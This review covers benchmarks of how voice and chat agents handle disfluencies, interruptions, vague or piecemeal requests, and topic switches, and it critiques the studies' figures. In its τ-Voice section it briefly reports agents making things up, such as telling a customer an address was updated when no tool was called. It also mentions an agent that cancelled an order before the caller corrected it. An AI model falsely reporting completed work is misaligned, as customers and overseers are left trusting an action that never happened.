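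### Generating disfluencies by instruction

Chavda and colleagues generated 3,500 training conversations between drivers and a car's assistant. GPT-4o first wrote 500 situations in each of seven areas, such as navigation and maintenance. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, then wrote the conversations turn by turn. They instructed it to write the driver's turns in the informal speech of someone who might be distracted, with hesitations and slips. The conversations contain repetitions, false starts, fillers, pauses (written as dots) and corrections such as "Turn left—no, wait, I mean right."

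Two evaluators compared 140 of these conversations with 140 from KVRET, an older in-car collection gathered from people. A program had inserted disfluencies into the drivers' lines in the KVRET conversations. On a five-point scale, the evaluators rated the model-written disfluencies higher for naturalness (4.2 against 3.6) and appropriateness (4.3 against 3.4), but slightly lower for clarity (4.0 against 4.2). A model that writes the slip and the sentence together can put the slip where a speaker might hesitate. But the conversations themselves also differed, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of the method.

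The evaluators also compared the generated conversations with unaltered KVRET ones. They rated the two almost equally natural, at 3.8 and 3.6, but when comparing them in pairs, they found the generated conversation more natural 118 times out of 140. They had no recordings of real drivers for comparison. Chavda and colleagues also trained small models on their conversations but tested them on largely fluent dialogues, so the results can't show whether the training helps with disfluency.

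### Disfluent questions read aloud

Voice systems come in two main designs. In a pipeline, a speech recogniser turns the audio into text and a language model answers the text. A speech model takes in the audio directly. *VOCALBENCH-DF* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 speech models with a pipeline made of Whisper, an OpenAI recogniser, and GPT-4o. The test used 2,300 general-knowledge questions read aloud by a speech synthesiser, with each question disrupted in nine ways.

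The score is accuracy on the disrupted questions divided by accuracy on the ordinary ones, so 0.82 means a relative drop of 18%.

| Disruption | What the system receives | Speech models, average | Whisper + GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | "the ca-ca-capital of France-France" | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Filler | "the capital of, um, France" | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Pause | Silences between words | 0.90 | 0.94 |
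| Correction | A wrong question, "No, wait, I mean", the right one | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Return | The question, unrelated talk, a reminder of the question | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| Restart | Unrelated talk, "Let's start over", the question | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| White noise | Hiss over the speech | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Music | Music behind the speech | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Other voices | Quieter speech in the background | 0.88 | 0.94 |
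| Average | | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Liu and colleagues report 0.97 for people. Their raters listened to a tenth of the recordings and judged whether the meaning was perceptible. The figure shows that the recordings were intelligible, which makes the test fair, but it doesn't measure how many questions a person would have answered correctly.

The pipeline's lead doesn't mean that speech models are inherently worse, since many of the 22 were built on small language models. GPT-4o-audio, which takes in sound directly, averaged 0.97 on eight of the disruptions, but white noise cut its accuracy by 80% and brought its overall score down to 0.89. Kimi-Audio, an open Chinese model, averaged 0.98, although it answered only 46% of the ordinary questions correctly, compared with 61% for the pipeline. Newer systems have replaced most of these models.

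### Hearing or understanding?

A voice system can transcribe the words wrongly, or transcribe them correctly and misjudge what the speaker wants. The pipeline helps separate these failures because GPT-4o receives only the transcript. Corrections barely lowered its score, even when the speaker asked three wrong questions before the right one. Severe repetition of whole words was also harmless (0.98), but the score dropped to 0.58 when the repeated sounds fell anywhere within words. Replacing Whisper with Wav2Vec, an older recogniser, raised that score to 0.68. The language model was the same both times, so much of the damage must have occurred in transcription.

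Speech models had the same weakness, averaging 0.95 for repeated words and 0.65 for sounds repeated anywhere in a word. This matters most to people who stammer, or whose speech has changed after a stroke or with Parkinson's disease.

Scores on self-corrections depended more on the underlying language model. Speech models averaged 0.52 when built on language models of up to 3 billion parameters, 0.81 with 3 to 8 billion, and 0.89 with more than 8 billion. The test was easy because the speaker announced each correction and then asked the whole question again, whereas ordinary self-corrections often replace a single word.

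Restarts may be a different problem. Most models scored either below 0.3 or above 0.85, and Liu and colleagues think the weaker ones focused on the unrelated opening talk. A simpler explanation is that some systems never processed the question. The opening talk lasted about 28 to 54 seconds, and Whisper's audio component, which many of the models share, works in 30-second windows. Several models that failed on restarts did well when the question came before the talk, as this explanation predicts.

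The pipeline's score also fell, for unexplained reasons, to 0.52 when about 95 seconds of talk followed the question. That much talk is only a few hundred words, which fits easily in GPT-4o's context window.

### Corrections that arrive too late

In VocalBench-DF, the recogniser had the whole recording before GPT-4o answered. An agent on the phone has to decide when the caller has finished, and the caller may make a correction after it has decided. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 recordings of 12 people making requests that required tools, such as a flight search.

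A live pipeline of Whisper and GPT-4o completed 17.6% of the requests with self-corrections, while OpenAI's GPT-Realtime completed 58.8%. These figures look like 3 and 10 successes out of 17. The sample is small, but the result reverses the pipeline's advantage in VocalBench-DF. Lin and colleagues suggest that Whisper sometimes finalised the first version of a sentence before the correction arrived, so GPT-4o never received it.

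Acting early caused the same kind of error in a speech model. One caller changed their destination from Rome to Milan and their date from June 1 to June 3, but Google's Gemini Live 3.1 had already searched for flights to Rome more than two seconds before the caller finished speaking. A needless search does no harm, but an agent that cancelled order 1002 before the caller said "sorry, 1001" couldn't undo the cancellation under τ-bench's policy. The policy's confirmation step would prevent this if the agent followed it.

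These scores don't show how much the self-corrections hurt performance, because there were no fluent versions of the requests for comparison. GPT-Realtime succeeded on 60% of all 100 requests, about the same as its rate on those with self-corrections. *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) describes a later system that often speaks during a caller's pauses but keeps listening, so its eventual tool call usually reflects the whole request.

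### The same tasks in text and by phone

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turned 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks from τ²-bench into phone calls. GPT-4.1 wrote the customer's lines and a speech synthesiser read them aloud. In the clean condition, callers had American accents and didn't interrupt. The realistic condition added varied accents, background noise, dropped audio, interruptions and remarks to other people in the room.

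| System | Text | Clean audio | Realistic audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 85% | | |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% | | |
| xAI's Grok voice agent | | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI's gpt-realtime-1.5 | | 49% | 35% |
| Google's Gemini Live 2.5 Flash | | 31% | 26% |

The fall from 85% to 51% is a poor measure of how much speech itself lowers scores, because GPT-5 with reasoning is a different and stronger model than those inside the voice agents. It could also reason before replying, which a phone agent mostly has no time to do. GPT-4.1, which answers without reasoning first, scored only three points higher than the best voice agent did on clean audio. The comparison between clean and realistic audio uses the same agent in both conditions, and scores there fell by 17% to 28% in relative terms.

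To find the causes, Ray and colleagues added the difficulties one at a time on the shop tasks. The three agents' average success rate was 55% with clean audio, 51% with noise, 47% with interruptions and other turn-taking behaviour, 44% with accents, and 38% with everything together. Accents lowered Grok's success rate by 18 points and Gemini's by one. Interruptions lowered the OpenAI agent's rate by 14 points, while Grok's apparently rose by four, which could easily be chance over 114 tasks. The callers used fillers such as "um", but the team didn't vary these, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of disfluency separately.

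The team also examined 91 failed calls on tasks that at least some systems could do under easier conditions. The agent made the first critical error in 77 of them. In 29 of those it reasoned badly, and in 26 it misheard the caller, often while taking down a name or email address that the caller was spelling out. In 12 it made something up. For example, one agent told a customer it had updated their address when it hadn't called any tool. Many of the failures would therefore remain even with better speech recognition.

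*Benchmarking Voice Agents in the Wild* (2026), the abstract of a talk that Ray is due to give at QCon AI in mid-December, attributes 94.8% of agent failures to problems with general conversational skills such as turn-taking and repair. The abstract's categories must be broader than those in the paper, where reasoning errors were the largest group.

### Picking up after an interruption

An agent on the phone has to tell a pause from the end of a turn, and a real interruption from a listener's "mm-hm". The newest results come from *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven systems in August and September 2026. In one test, a synthesised caller stopped for 1.5 seconds in the middle of a sentence. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2.1 waited through 87% of these pauses, its newer GPT-Live through 77%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live through 46%. A simulated pipeline that treated half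 a second of silence as the end of a turn did not wait through any of them.

GPT-Live seemed to wait through callers' pauses mostly because its replies took about 1.5 seconds to reach them over the network. According to its server's clock, it spoke during 28 of the 30 pauses. It would interrupt more people on a faster connection.

All three systems answered at least 90% of real interruptions correctly. But when the caller just said "ok" or "mhm", gpt-realtime-2.1 lost track of its answer half the time, while GPT-Live did so once in 30 tries.

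Stopping at the right moment is of little use if the agent then loses its place. Salimi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IHBench*, tested what models say next, using 428 interruptions in 45 synthetic customer-service conversations. Each model received the conversation up to the interruption, with the customer's side as audio, and wrote the agent's next turn. Another language model then judged whether the reply met between two and four criteria written for that interruption. This is the share of replies that met all of them:

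| The customer interrupts with | The agent should | GPT Realtime 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A relevant detail or question | Deal with it and resume | 76% | 82% | 75% |
| A new topic | Answer, then return to the task | 76% | 82% | 78% |
| An objection | Reassure and offer alternatives | 72% | 71% | 75% |
| A correction of something said earlier | Accept it and carry on | 73% | 57% | 63% |
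| Impatience | Skip the explanation | 52% | 66% | 58% |
| "Mm-hm" | Continue from the exact point of the break | 19% | 13% | 68% |

Only 25 of the interruptions were corrections, so the differences in that row could be due to chance. In a typical failure, the agent was reading back an email address when the customer cut in to remove a hyphen. The poor reply accepted the change but did not mention the summary that the agent was about to send.

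The "mm-hm" result is clearer, with 60 cases and the older Gemini model far ahead of its successor. This kind of failure is also the least serious in the table. A model failed if it acknowledged the "mm-hm" or restarted its sentence, which would irritate a customer but needn't spoil the task. A phone system could also avoid the problem by not stopping for such sounds.

The judge's ratings on these criteria matched those of human raters 71% of the time, and the raters agreed with one another 73% of the time. What counts as good recovery is partly a matter of opinion, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

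Salimi and colleagues also replaced the customer's audio with a transcript. This made no practical difference for six Gemini configurations, so their failures to recover had little to do with processing audio. Nine configurations of open models did better with text, by about six points on the criteria and eight on a separate measure of task progress.

### Real voices and synthetic ones

Nearly all of these tests used synthetic speech, but Scale AI, a company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers, recorded real speech for *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark contains 452 conversations with 47 speakers, who improvised around an outline. One set of tasks tests how models handle spoken edits, such as "Let's make it four yuccas, hmm no six."

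To measure the effect of real speech, the team transcribed 385 of the conversations with Whisper and used a synthesiser to turn the transcripts into speech. The table shows the share of final replies that met every requirement.

| Model and form of reply | Real recordings | Synthetic speech |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, text | 55.6% | 56.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 47.5% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o Audio Preview, text | 27.3% | 28.1% |
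| GPT Realtime, text | 24.2% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4o Audio Preview, speech | 24.4% | 23.6% |
| GPT Realtime, speech | 20.5% | 20.0% |

All seven models that replied in text did worse on the real recordings, though mostly by only one or two points, and one point is about four conversations. The three that replied in speech did marginally better on the real recordings. GPT Realtime's score for text replies fell by 18% in relative terms. Siegel's summary on Scale's website gives the largest drop as 21.5%, which is the same gap divided by the lower score. The summary also says that the best Gemini models did better on real speech, but the paper's figures show that they did worse.

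This comparison may overstate how much real speech lowers model performance. Contributors kept talking until GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro failed, so the collection probably contains more hard-to-understand recordings than a set of ordinary calls would. The comparison also can't separate the effect of disfluency from those of accent and sound quality, because transcription and synthesis reduce all three at once.

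On the same 385 conversations, Gosai and colleagues also compared models given the recordings with models given transcripts. Gemini 3 Pro did better with the recordings (55.6%) than with Whisper's transcripts (49.9%), while Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with the transcripts (45.7% against 41.6%). From transcripts, GPT-5 scored 51.2% and GPT-4o 28.6%. Scores differed much more between language models than between sound and text.

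### Slips in writing

People can delete typing mistakes before sending a message, so written messages tend to contain misspellings, informal wording and rambling rather than audible self-corrections. In *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight*, Mama, Sheri and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write patients' descriptions of their symptoms in three versions: plain, chatty (80 to 220 words) and rambling (150 to 390 words). They trained three small models to name the illness from plain descriptions, then tested them on all three versions.

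| Description | Flan-T5 | BERT | ClinicalBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 97.1% | 98.3% | 97.9% |
| Chatty | 92.5% | 86.7% | 83.8% |
| Rambling | 87.1% | 79.2% | 86.2% |

Relative to the plain descriptions, performance on the rambling ones dropped 19% for BERT and 10% for Flan-T5. ClinicalBERT did slightly better on the rambling versions than on the chatty ones. If the test set had 240 descriptions, which would fit all the percentages, that improvement amounts to six patients.

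Some of the noise may have changed the correct answer. In the published example, the plain version describes sensitive skin and dented nails, and the answer is psoriasis. The rambling version adds itching, hives, pollen and a new cat. A doctor might reasonably suspect an allergy, but a model that gave that answer would be marked wrong. Length is another complication, because BERT can take in only 512 tokens at once and the longest descriptions approach or exceed that limit.

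The study also provides little evidence about misspelling, since its noise consists mainly of digressions and folksy phrasing, and it didn't include a current chat model. The nearest evidence on current models comes from StressSim, which rarely settled on surface noise when it searched for ways to make newer agents fail.

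## How well do models handle vague requests and details that arrive late?

A misspelled request usually still contains everything the agent needs, but a vague one may not. Suppose a customer with several pending orders writes "Please cancel my last order." This is ambiguous because they could mean the newest order or the last one on a list the agent just showed them. If they name the order but not the reason the shop requires, a detail is missing. Details can also arrive over several messages. The customer might say that they want to cancel something, then that it's a lamp, then that it's the lamp going to their old address.

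In the first two cases, the agent should check the records and ask the customer only if the answer isn't there. It has to ask for the customer's reason for cancelling, because no database holds that. When details arrive gradually, the agent should hold off on irreversible actions and reconsider its early answers whenever the customer adds something.

Stating an assumption and proceeding can also be reasonable. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write long research reports, sorts their responses to vague requests into three groups: asking, stating an assumption and proceeding, and showing no sign of having noticed the vagueness. A reader who disagrees with a stated assumption can request a new report, but asking is safer before a cancellation because it is final.

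### Scoring a good question

A scripted user can't answer questions, and an agent can pass a database check with a lucky guess, so a fair test needs either a user who can reply or some credit for asking. It also needs some requests that are clear enough to act on, since otherwise an agent could do well by always asking. *AgentAbstain* (2026) therefore pairs its ambiguous and incomplete requests with versions on which the agent should act.

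Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, introduced RUT-Bench, which has 234 tasks in seven versions each, one with a clear user and six with difficult ones. They tested 19 models, all of them from before the summer of 2026. Five proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded on an average of 42.9% of tasks with the clear user and 23.5% when the user left out essential details. That relative drop of 45% was the largest of the six. Contradictory requests caused a drop of 21% and impatience 11%. (Wang and colleagues reported the opposite order for ambiguity and contradiction in AgentNoiseBench, although their detailed scores don't support it.)

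The 45% probably overstates the models' weakness. Language models wrote all the user's messages in advance, and Yang and colleagues describe no simulated user who could answer a question. Yet their instructions for removing details allow tasks where the agent can get the missing detail only by asking. An agent that looked up the customer's orders and then asked which one to cancel would fail, and Yang and colleagues would class this as "premature termination" in their error analysis. They see such failures as excessive caution and want models to infer more. That criticism is fair if an earlier message contains the missing detail, but otherwise the agent would have to guess. They also had a language-model judge score whether agents asked when they needed to, but their published results cover only honesty and disciplined use of tools.

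Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, left questions unanswered too, but estimated what this cost the agents. They took 48 computer tasks, such as transcribing audio or setting file permissions, and made part of each request ambiguous or removed it. For example, a request to count the lines in a file became a request for a suitable summary, or named the file without saying what to do with it. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its context and runs its tools). Their estimate for each run is:

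estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the agent's success rate on the complete version of the task. An agent that asked therefore scores F, its expected score with full information.

| Unclear part of the request | Ambiguous | Ambiguous, questions answered (estimate) | Missing | Missing, questions answered (estimate) |
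|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 31.6% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, such as which source to use | 27.8% | 34.4% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Restrictions on what the agent may do | 33.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

With complete requests, the agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs. Missing information lowered the success rate more than ambiguous information did in every row, but the zero for missing restrictions is hard to interpret. Every agent that finished the work broke the restriction, but nobody had told the agents about it, and they had little reason to ask about a rule they didn't know existed.

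The agents asked questions in only about 14% of the runs with unclear requests. The rate was 27% in the NullClaw harness, compared with 9% to 11% in the others. Agents in the Codex harness had a success rate 2.3 points higher than those in NullClaw, but if the agents' questions had been answered, NullClaw would have led by an estimated 6.4 points.

The best-known study of details that arrive late found that models do much worse with them than with details they have from the start. The estimate assumes that an agent does equally well with both.

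### One instruction in several messages

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions from existing tests into pieces. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. The first piece asks only how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later pieces give the rate, the target and the melting. An assistant that answers before the melting is mentioned will give three hours instead of the correct five.

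GPT-4o-mini played the user. At each turn it chose the piece that best fitted the conversation, reworded it and sent it, so a sensible question from the assistant could draw out the relevant piece. Nobody told the assistant that more details were coming. The conversation ended when the assistant gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out, so a wrong early guess did not by itself count as a failure.

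To find out why scores fell, the team compared several ways of presenting the same information:

- Full: the original instruction in one message.
- Combined: all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list.
- Gradual: at most one piece per turn.
- Recap: the gradual version, followed by a message that repeats every piece.
- Snowball: the gradual version, with each message also repeating the earlier pieces.

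The difference between the full and combined scores shows the effect of rewording, because the model gets everything at once in both. The difference between combined and gradual shows the effect of spreading the pieces over several turns. The team ran 15 models ten times on each instruction in these three conditions. These are the scores out of 100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time:

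| Task | Full | Combined | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a Python function | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Writing a database query | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Calling software tools | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Solving a maths problem | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Describing a table of data | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summarising documents | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Averaged over all models and tasks, the combined score was about 95% of the full score, and the gradual score was 61% of it. Rewording therefore accounts for only about 5 points of the 39% relative drop, though it mattered more for the smallest models. Rewording can also matter for systems that search documents before answering. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that breaking up a question changes what the search finds even if the meaning stays the same.

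Multiple turns alone don't cause the loss. When GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time, they did about as well as with the whole document. A new sentence doesn't make the earlier translation wrong, whereas learning that snowballs melt changes the entire answer. When instructions of that second kind were split up, both models became much less reliable with only two pieces, and eight were not much worse.

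### Lower ability or lower reliability?

A lower average could mean that a model can no longer do the task, or that it does it less consistently. Laban and colleagues separate these using the ten runs on each instruction:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by an average of 16% from the full condition to the gradual one, while unreliability rose by 112%. In the gradual condition, the scores of a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction differed by about 50 points. Laban and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from lower reliability.

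The split between aptitude and unreliability depends partly on how they are defined. Four of the six tasks are pass or fail, so each run scores 0 or 100. A model that passes all ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it then passes only six, its aptitude is still 100 but its unreliability is also 100, so the whole loss counts as unreliability. The result still shows that models could sometimes find the right answer on many instructions, which would make it worthwhile for a user to start again.

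Even with the randomness in wording set to its lowest level for both the assistant and the simulated user, GPT-4o's unreliability was 29.7 when instructions arrived gradually, compared with 2.8 when they were given in full. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

Laban and colleagues attribute the failures to four behaviors. Models answer too early and fill the gaps with assumptions, build on their own wrong answers, give too little weight to the middle turns, and write long replies that introduce more assumptions. Performance dropped about as much for the two reasoning models tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, as for the others.

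### The intent-mismatch account

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, agree that models guess too early, but consider this a sensible result of training them to be helpful. When a particular user's meaning is unclear, a model assumes the user means what a typical user would. They think the conversation goes wrong because the model then misreads the user's next fragment as agreement with that assumption.

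Liu and colleagues' remedy is a mediator, a language model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request and passes it to the assistant. To guide the mediator, another model compares failed conversations with the complete instructions for the same tasks and writes a short list of rules. They used five examples per task to produce the rules and left those examples out of the test. They also put the pieces in a logical order, in case a jumbled order was confusing the models. The table shows average success over five runs on the four pass-or-fail tasks.

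| Model | Full | Gradual | Gradual, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

The mediator recovered between 55% and 62% of the loss, though GPT-5.2's four task scores for full instructions actually average 91.1%, which would put its recovery at 57%. The order of the pieces seems to matter little, since GPT-4o-mini scored only three points higher with gradual instructions than it did in the original study. Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem either. A system that stored and retrieved facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only to 56.5%.

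Liu and colleagues argue that larger models and better training can't close the gap by themselves. As evidence, they say that models of all sizes in Laban and colleagues' study lost a nearly constant 60% of their performance. But the study's results show that models kept about 60%. Liu and colleagues also didn't test whether the mediator can adapt to an individual's way of speaking, because the same simulator played every user. They acknowledge that the benchmark's users are very similar.

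### Do the two accounts conflict?

The two accounts are compatible as descriptions of what happens. A mismatch between what the user meant and what the model assumed can explain why the first guess is wrong, and the model's reliance on its earlier replies can explain why the mistake persists. But the accounts conflict over whether better training could solve the problem, and the evidence on that point favours Laban and colleagues.

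Liu and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that the conversation lacks the information needed to work out what the user wants. That is true in the early turns, but by the end the user has supplied every detail. Models can also understand these details. On the same four tasks, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4% when it received the details as a plain list, compared with 73.9% when it received the mediator's rewritten request. These figures come from separate experiments, but they suggest that the model needed to start over with all the details more than it needed a mediator to interpret them.

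The recap condition supports this. Its last message contains the same pieces as the combined list, yet GPT-4o scored 76.6% with the recap and 90.9% with the list. The 14-point difference must come mainly from the conversation before the recap, including the model's own replies. Liu and colleagues' mediator clarifies the request but also removes those replies, and its first published rule is to take facts only from the user and ignore what the AI said. Its success could therefore come from either the clarification or the removal.

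Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the effect of earlier replies more directly. They replaced every assistant reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the same model write a new final answer. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the effect varied greatly by task. Scores for calling tools rose by 0.223, while scores for programming fell by 0.133, perhaps because the earlier drafts contained useful code. On pass-or-fail tasks, the change turned 51% of the failures into passes and 15% of the passes into failures.

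A model's own replies therefore hurt its performance considerably in some conversations but explain only a small part of the average loss. The experiment may understate their effect, because deleting the replies also removed any questions the model had asked, which left the user's answers without context. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) had already found that removing past replies partly restored performance on the maths problems.

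Li and colleagues also provide newer scores. When instructions came gradually instead of all at once, scores fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.193 for GPT-4o. The newer models still have the problem, but less severely. They also cite earlier work that reduced the loss through training, which counts against the claim that only a mediator or something like it can help.

These experiments don't show how large the loss would be with real users. Laban and colleagues think they have underestimated it, because their simulated user always supplies every detail in the end and never gives up. Liu and colleagues point out that the same simulated user is "lazy" and never corrects a wrong assumption. A real user who saw the assistant calculate three hours for the snowballs might immediately object that some of them melt. The first difference would make the loss larger with real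 users and the second would make it smaller, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses questions from real patients, offers a little evidence. The average score of GPT-5's answers fell from 75.2 on a patient's first question to 59.0 on the first follow-up. However, follow-up questions may be harder, and the study has no version in which the patient asked everything at once.

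### When the user's answer is wrong

Asking a question helps only if the agent checks the reply. In *Investigating Answer Validation Using Noise Identification and Classification in Goal-Oriented Dialogues* (Mirabi, Ofoghi and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, interviewed simulated business owners to collect the facts for an optimisation problem, such as how much land to give each crop. About one in ten answers across the 1,101 conversations was deliberately bad. For example, one nut farmer said that 40% of the farm was almonds and 76% was pecans.

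The researchers read every question that followed a bad answer and checked whether it tried to repeat the earlier question, ask for clarification or confirm the answer. In almost 59% of cases, Gemini did none of these. This was sometimes reasonable, because 186 of the 1,014 bad answers left after the researchers corrected the labels contained the right information along with unnecessary detail, and there was nothing to resolve. Even if Gemini ignored all 186, it would still have passed over about half of the rest. These included sums that didn't add up, contradictions, implausible numbers and unfinished sentences.

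Gemini may have recognised many of these errors if asked. Some of the models that Mirabi and colleagues instructed or trained to check answers were good at spotting wrong ones, though less good at naming the type of error. A separate check after each reply might therefore be an easy improvement, but the study is too old to show whether current agents need it.

Newer models can still be too ready to accept what a user suggests. *Stop Listening to Me!* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presented the options of multiple-choice medical questions one at a time, as suggestions from the user. On difficult published cases, GPT-5.2's accuracy was only 2.3 points lower than when it saw all the options together. When the team removed the correct option, so that the model had to keep answering "none of the above", the gap in success rate was 29.5 points. The one-at-a-time format was stricter, because changing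 an answer even once counted as failure, but the model was clearly much worse at resisting wrong suggestions when it had no answer of its own to defend.

### Getting models to ask

Models have long tended to guess when a request leaves out details. *Learning to Ask* (2024) gives the example of a user who asks about today's weather without naming a place, so the agent can't use its weather tool properly. Agents in that study tended to invent missing details rather than ask for them, according to *AgentAbstain*'s review of earlier work. The same review cites a test of ten models that asked too few questions, and did so increasingly as the conversation went on.

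Telling models to ask more questions doesn't reliably help them handle vague requests. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given such instructions either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) suggests that models ask safe, generic questions because developers mainly train them to answer questions and give them no signal for how much a question reduces uncertainty.

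Both papers propose measuring how informative a question is. Li, Wu and Meng's training method, CIGAsk, scores a question by how much the user's reply helps a second, unchanging model predict the right answer:

information gain = log p(right answer, given the reply) − log p(right answer, without the reply)

If a customer with two pending orders asks to cancel one, "Do you mean the lamp or the kettle?" would score high because the customer's reply settles which order to cancel. "Could you tell me more?" would score lower if the customer just repeated that they wanted to cancel. The model learns when to ask from a separate reward or penalty, based on whether the training data marks the request as ambiguous. To train its own agent this way, a company would need a collection of customer requests labeled with the right outcome and whether each request is ambiguous.

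## How well do models handle several topics in one conversation?

In the experiments on late details, every message belonged to the same task. Customers also bring up other subjects, and these can mix with the task in three ways.

| Case | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant aside | The agent asks the customer to confirm the lamp cancellation. "Yes. It's pouring here, by the way." | Keep the order details, drop the weather and cancel |
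| Switch to a new task | After the agent cancels the lamp order, the customer writes "Now I'd like to return a toaster." | Keep the customer's verified identity, drop the lamp's order number and the reason for cancelling |
| Two tasks interleaved | The agent asks why the customer is cancelling the lamp. The customer asks when the kettle will arrive, then writes "No longer needed." | Answer about the kettle, then resume the cancellation and apply the reason to the lamp |

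An agent ignores a request if it mistakes a change of topic for a digression, and it abandons the task if it makes the opposite mistake. Digressions were the most damaging of the four behaviours that Shim and colleagues tested, even though they look like the easiest case.

### Recognising a switch

In *Beyond Continuity* (2026), Sinha, Steck and colleagues at Netflix tested whether ten models notice a change of topic. They joined the openings of unrelated conversations, so they knew exactly where each switch came. For every user message, the model had to reply, label the message as a new topic or a continuation, and list the relevant earlier messages, of which there are none at a switch.

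The team scored the labels with F1, which combines missed switches and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect result. On factual questions, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.97, GPT-4o 0.70 and Llama 3.1 8B 0.62. Llama also listed old messages as relevant at 88% of the switches, while the other two did so at fewer than 1%. Casual chat was harder, with o3 scoring 0.76 and listing old messages at 31% of switches. When the user announced the change with a phrase such as "switching gears", o3's score rose to 0.86 and it listed old messages at 18% of switches. Listing an old message doesn't prove that a model would misuse it in a reply, and the team didn't measure this.

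Sinha and colleagues also found that models detect topic switches less well later in a conversation. Part of this decline may come from how F1 is calculated. Suppose a model catches every switch but raises a false alarm on 5% of other messages. Its F1 would be about 0.95 with one switch and two other messages, but about 0.67 with one switch and 20 other messages, even though it still catches every switch.

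### A rule, a tool and a booking

*Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Myung, 2026) compares single messages with longer conversations on three tasks. GPT-5 generated roughly 100 dialogues of each type for each task.

- Keeping a rule: the user asks for answers of at most five sentences, then asks something that invites a long one. In the single-turn version, both are in the same message. In the multi-turn version, the conversation runs to between 5 and 15 turns.
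- Choosing a tool: the model picks one of six tools, such as weather or stock prices, for the user's last request. The multi-turn version has 6 to 16 turns and mixes requests for two to six tools.
- Tracking a booking: the model extracts the date, time and number of people for a restaurant table. In the multi-turn version, the user changes their mind, makes small talk or mentions other people's bookings.

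The table shows accuracy in percent, with the single-turn figure first.

| Model | Rule | Tool | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 → 89 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 89 |
| GPT-4o | 96 → 63 | 100 → 99 | 100 → 86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93 → 24 | 100 → 93 | 96 → 84 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92 → 33 | 100 → 98 | 92 → 79 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92 → 54 | 100 → 47 | 100 → 89 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83 → 27 | 100 → 89 | 98 → 88 |
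| Qwen3-4B | 84 → 32 | 100 → 58 | 97 → 83 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 58 → 20 | 100 → 71 | 100 → 89 |
| Ministral 8B | 27 → 11 | 99 → 37 | 100 → 88 |
| Average | 80 → 39 | 100 → 77 | 98 → 86 |

The average relative drops are 51% for the rule, 23% for the tool and 12% for the booking. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier.

In a typical failure on the first task, the user asked about the rise and fall of the Byzantine Empire and the model exceeded the limit by replying with thirteen sentences. GPT-5, which wrote the script, was told to keep every earlier assistant reply within the limit, so the tested model had examples to copy as well as the rule itself. Myung says the turns in between cover unrelated topics, but the same instructions asked GPT-5 for a conversation about a single topic. The largest performance drop in the study may therefore have little to do with changing the subject.

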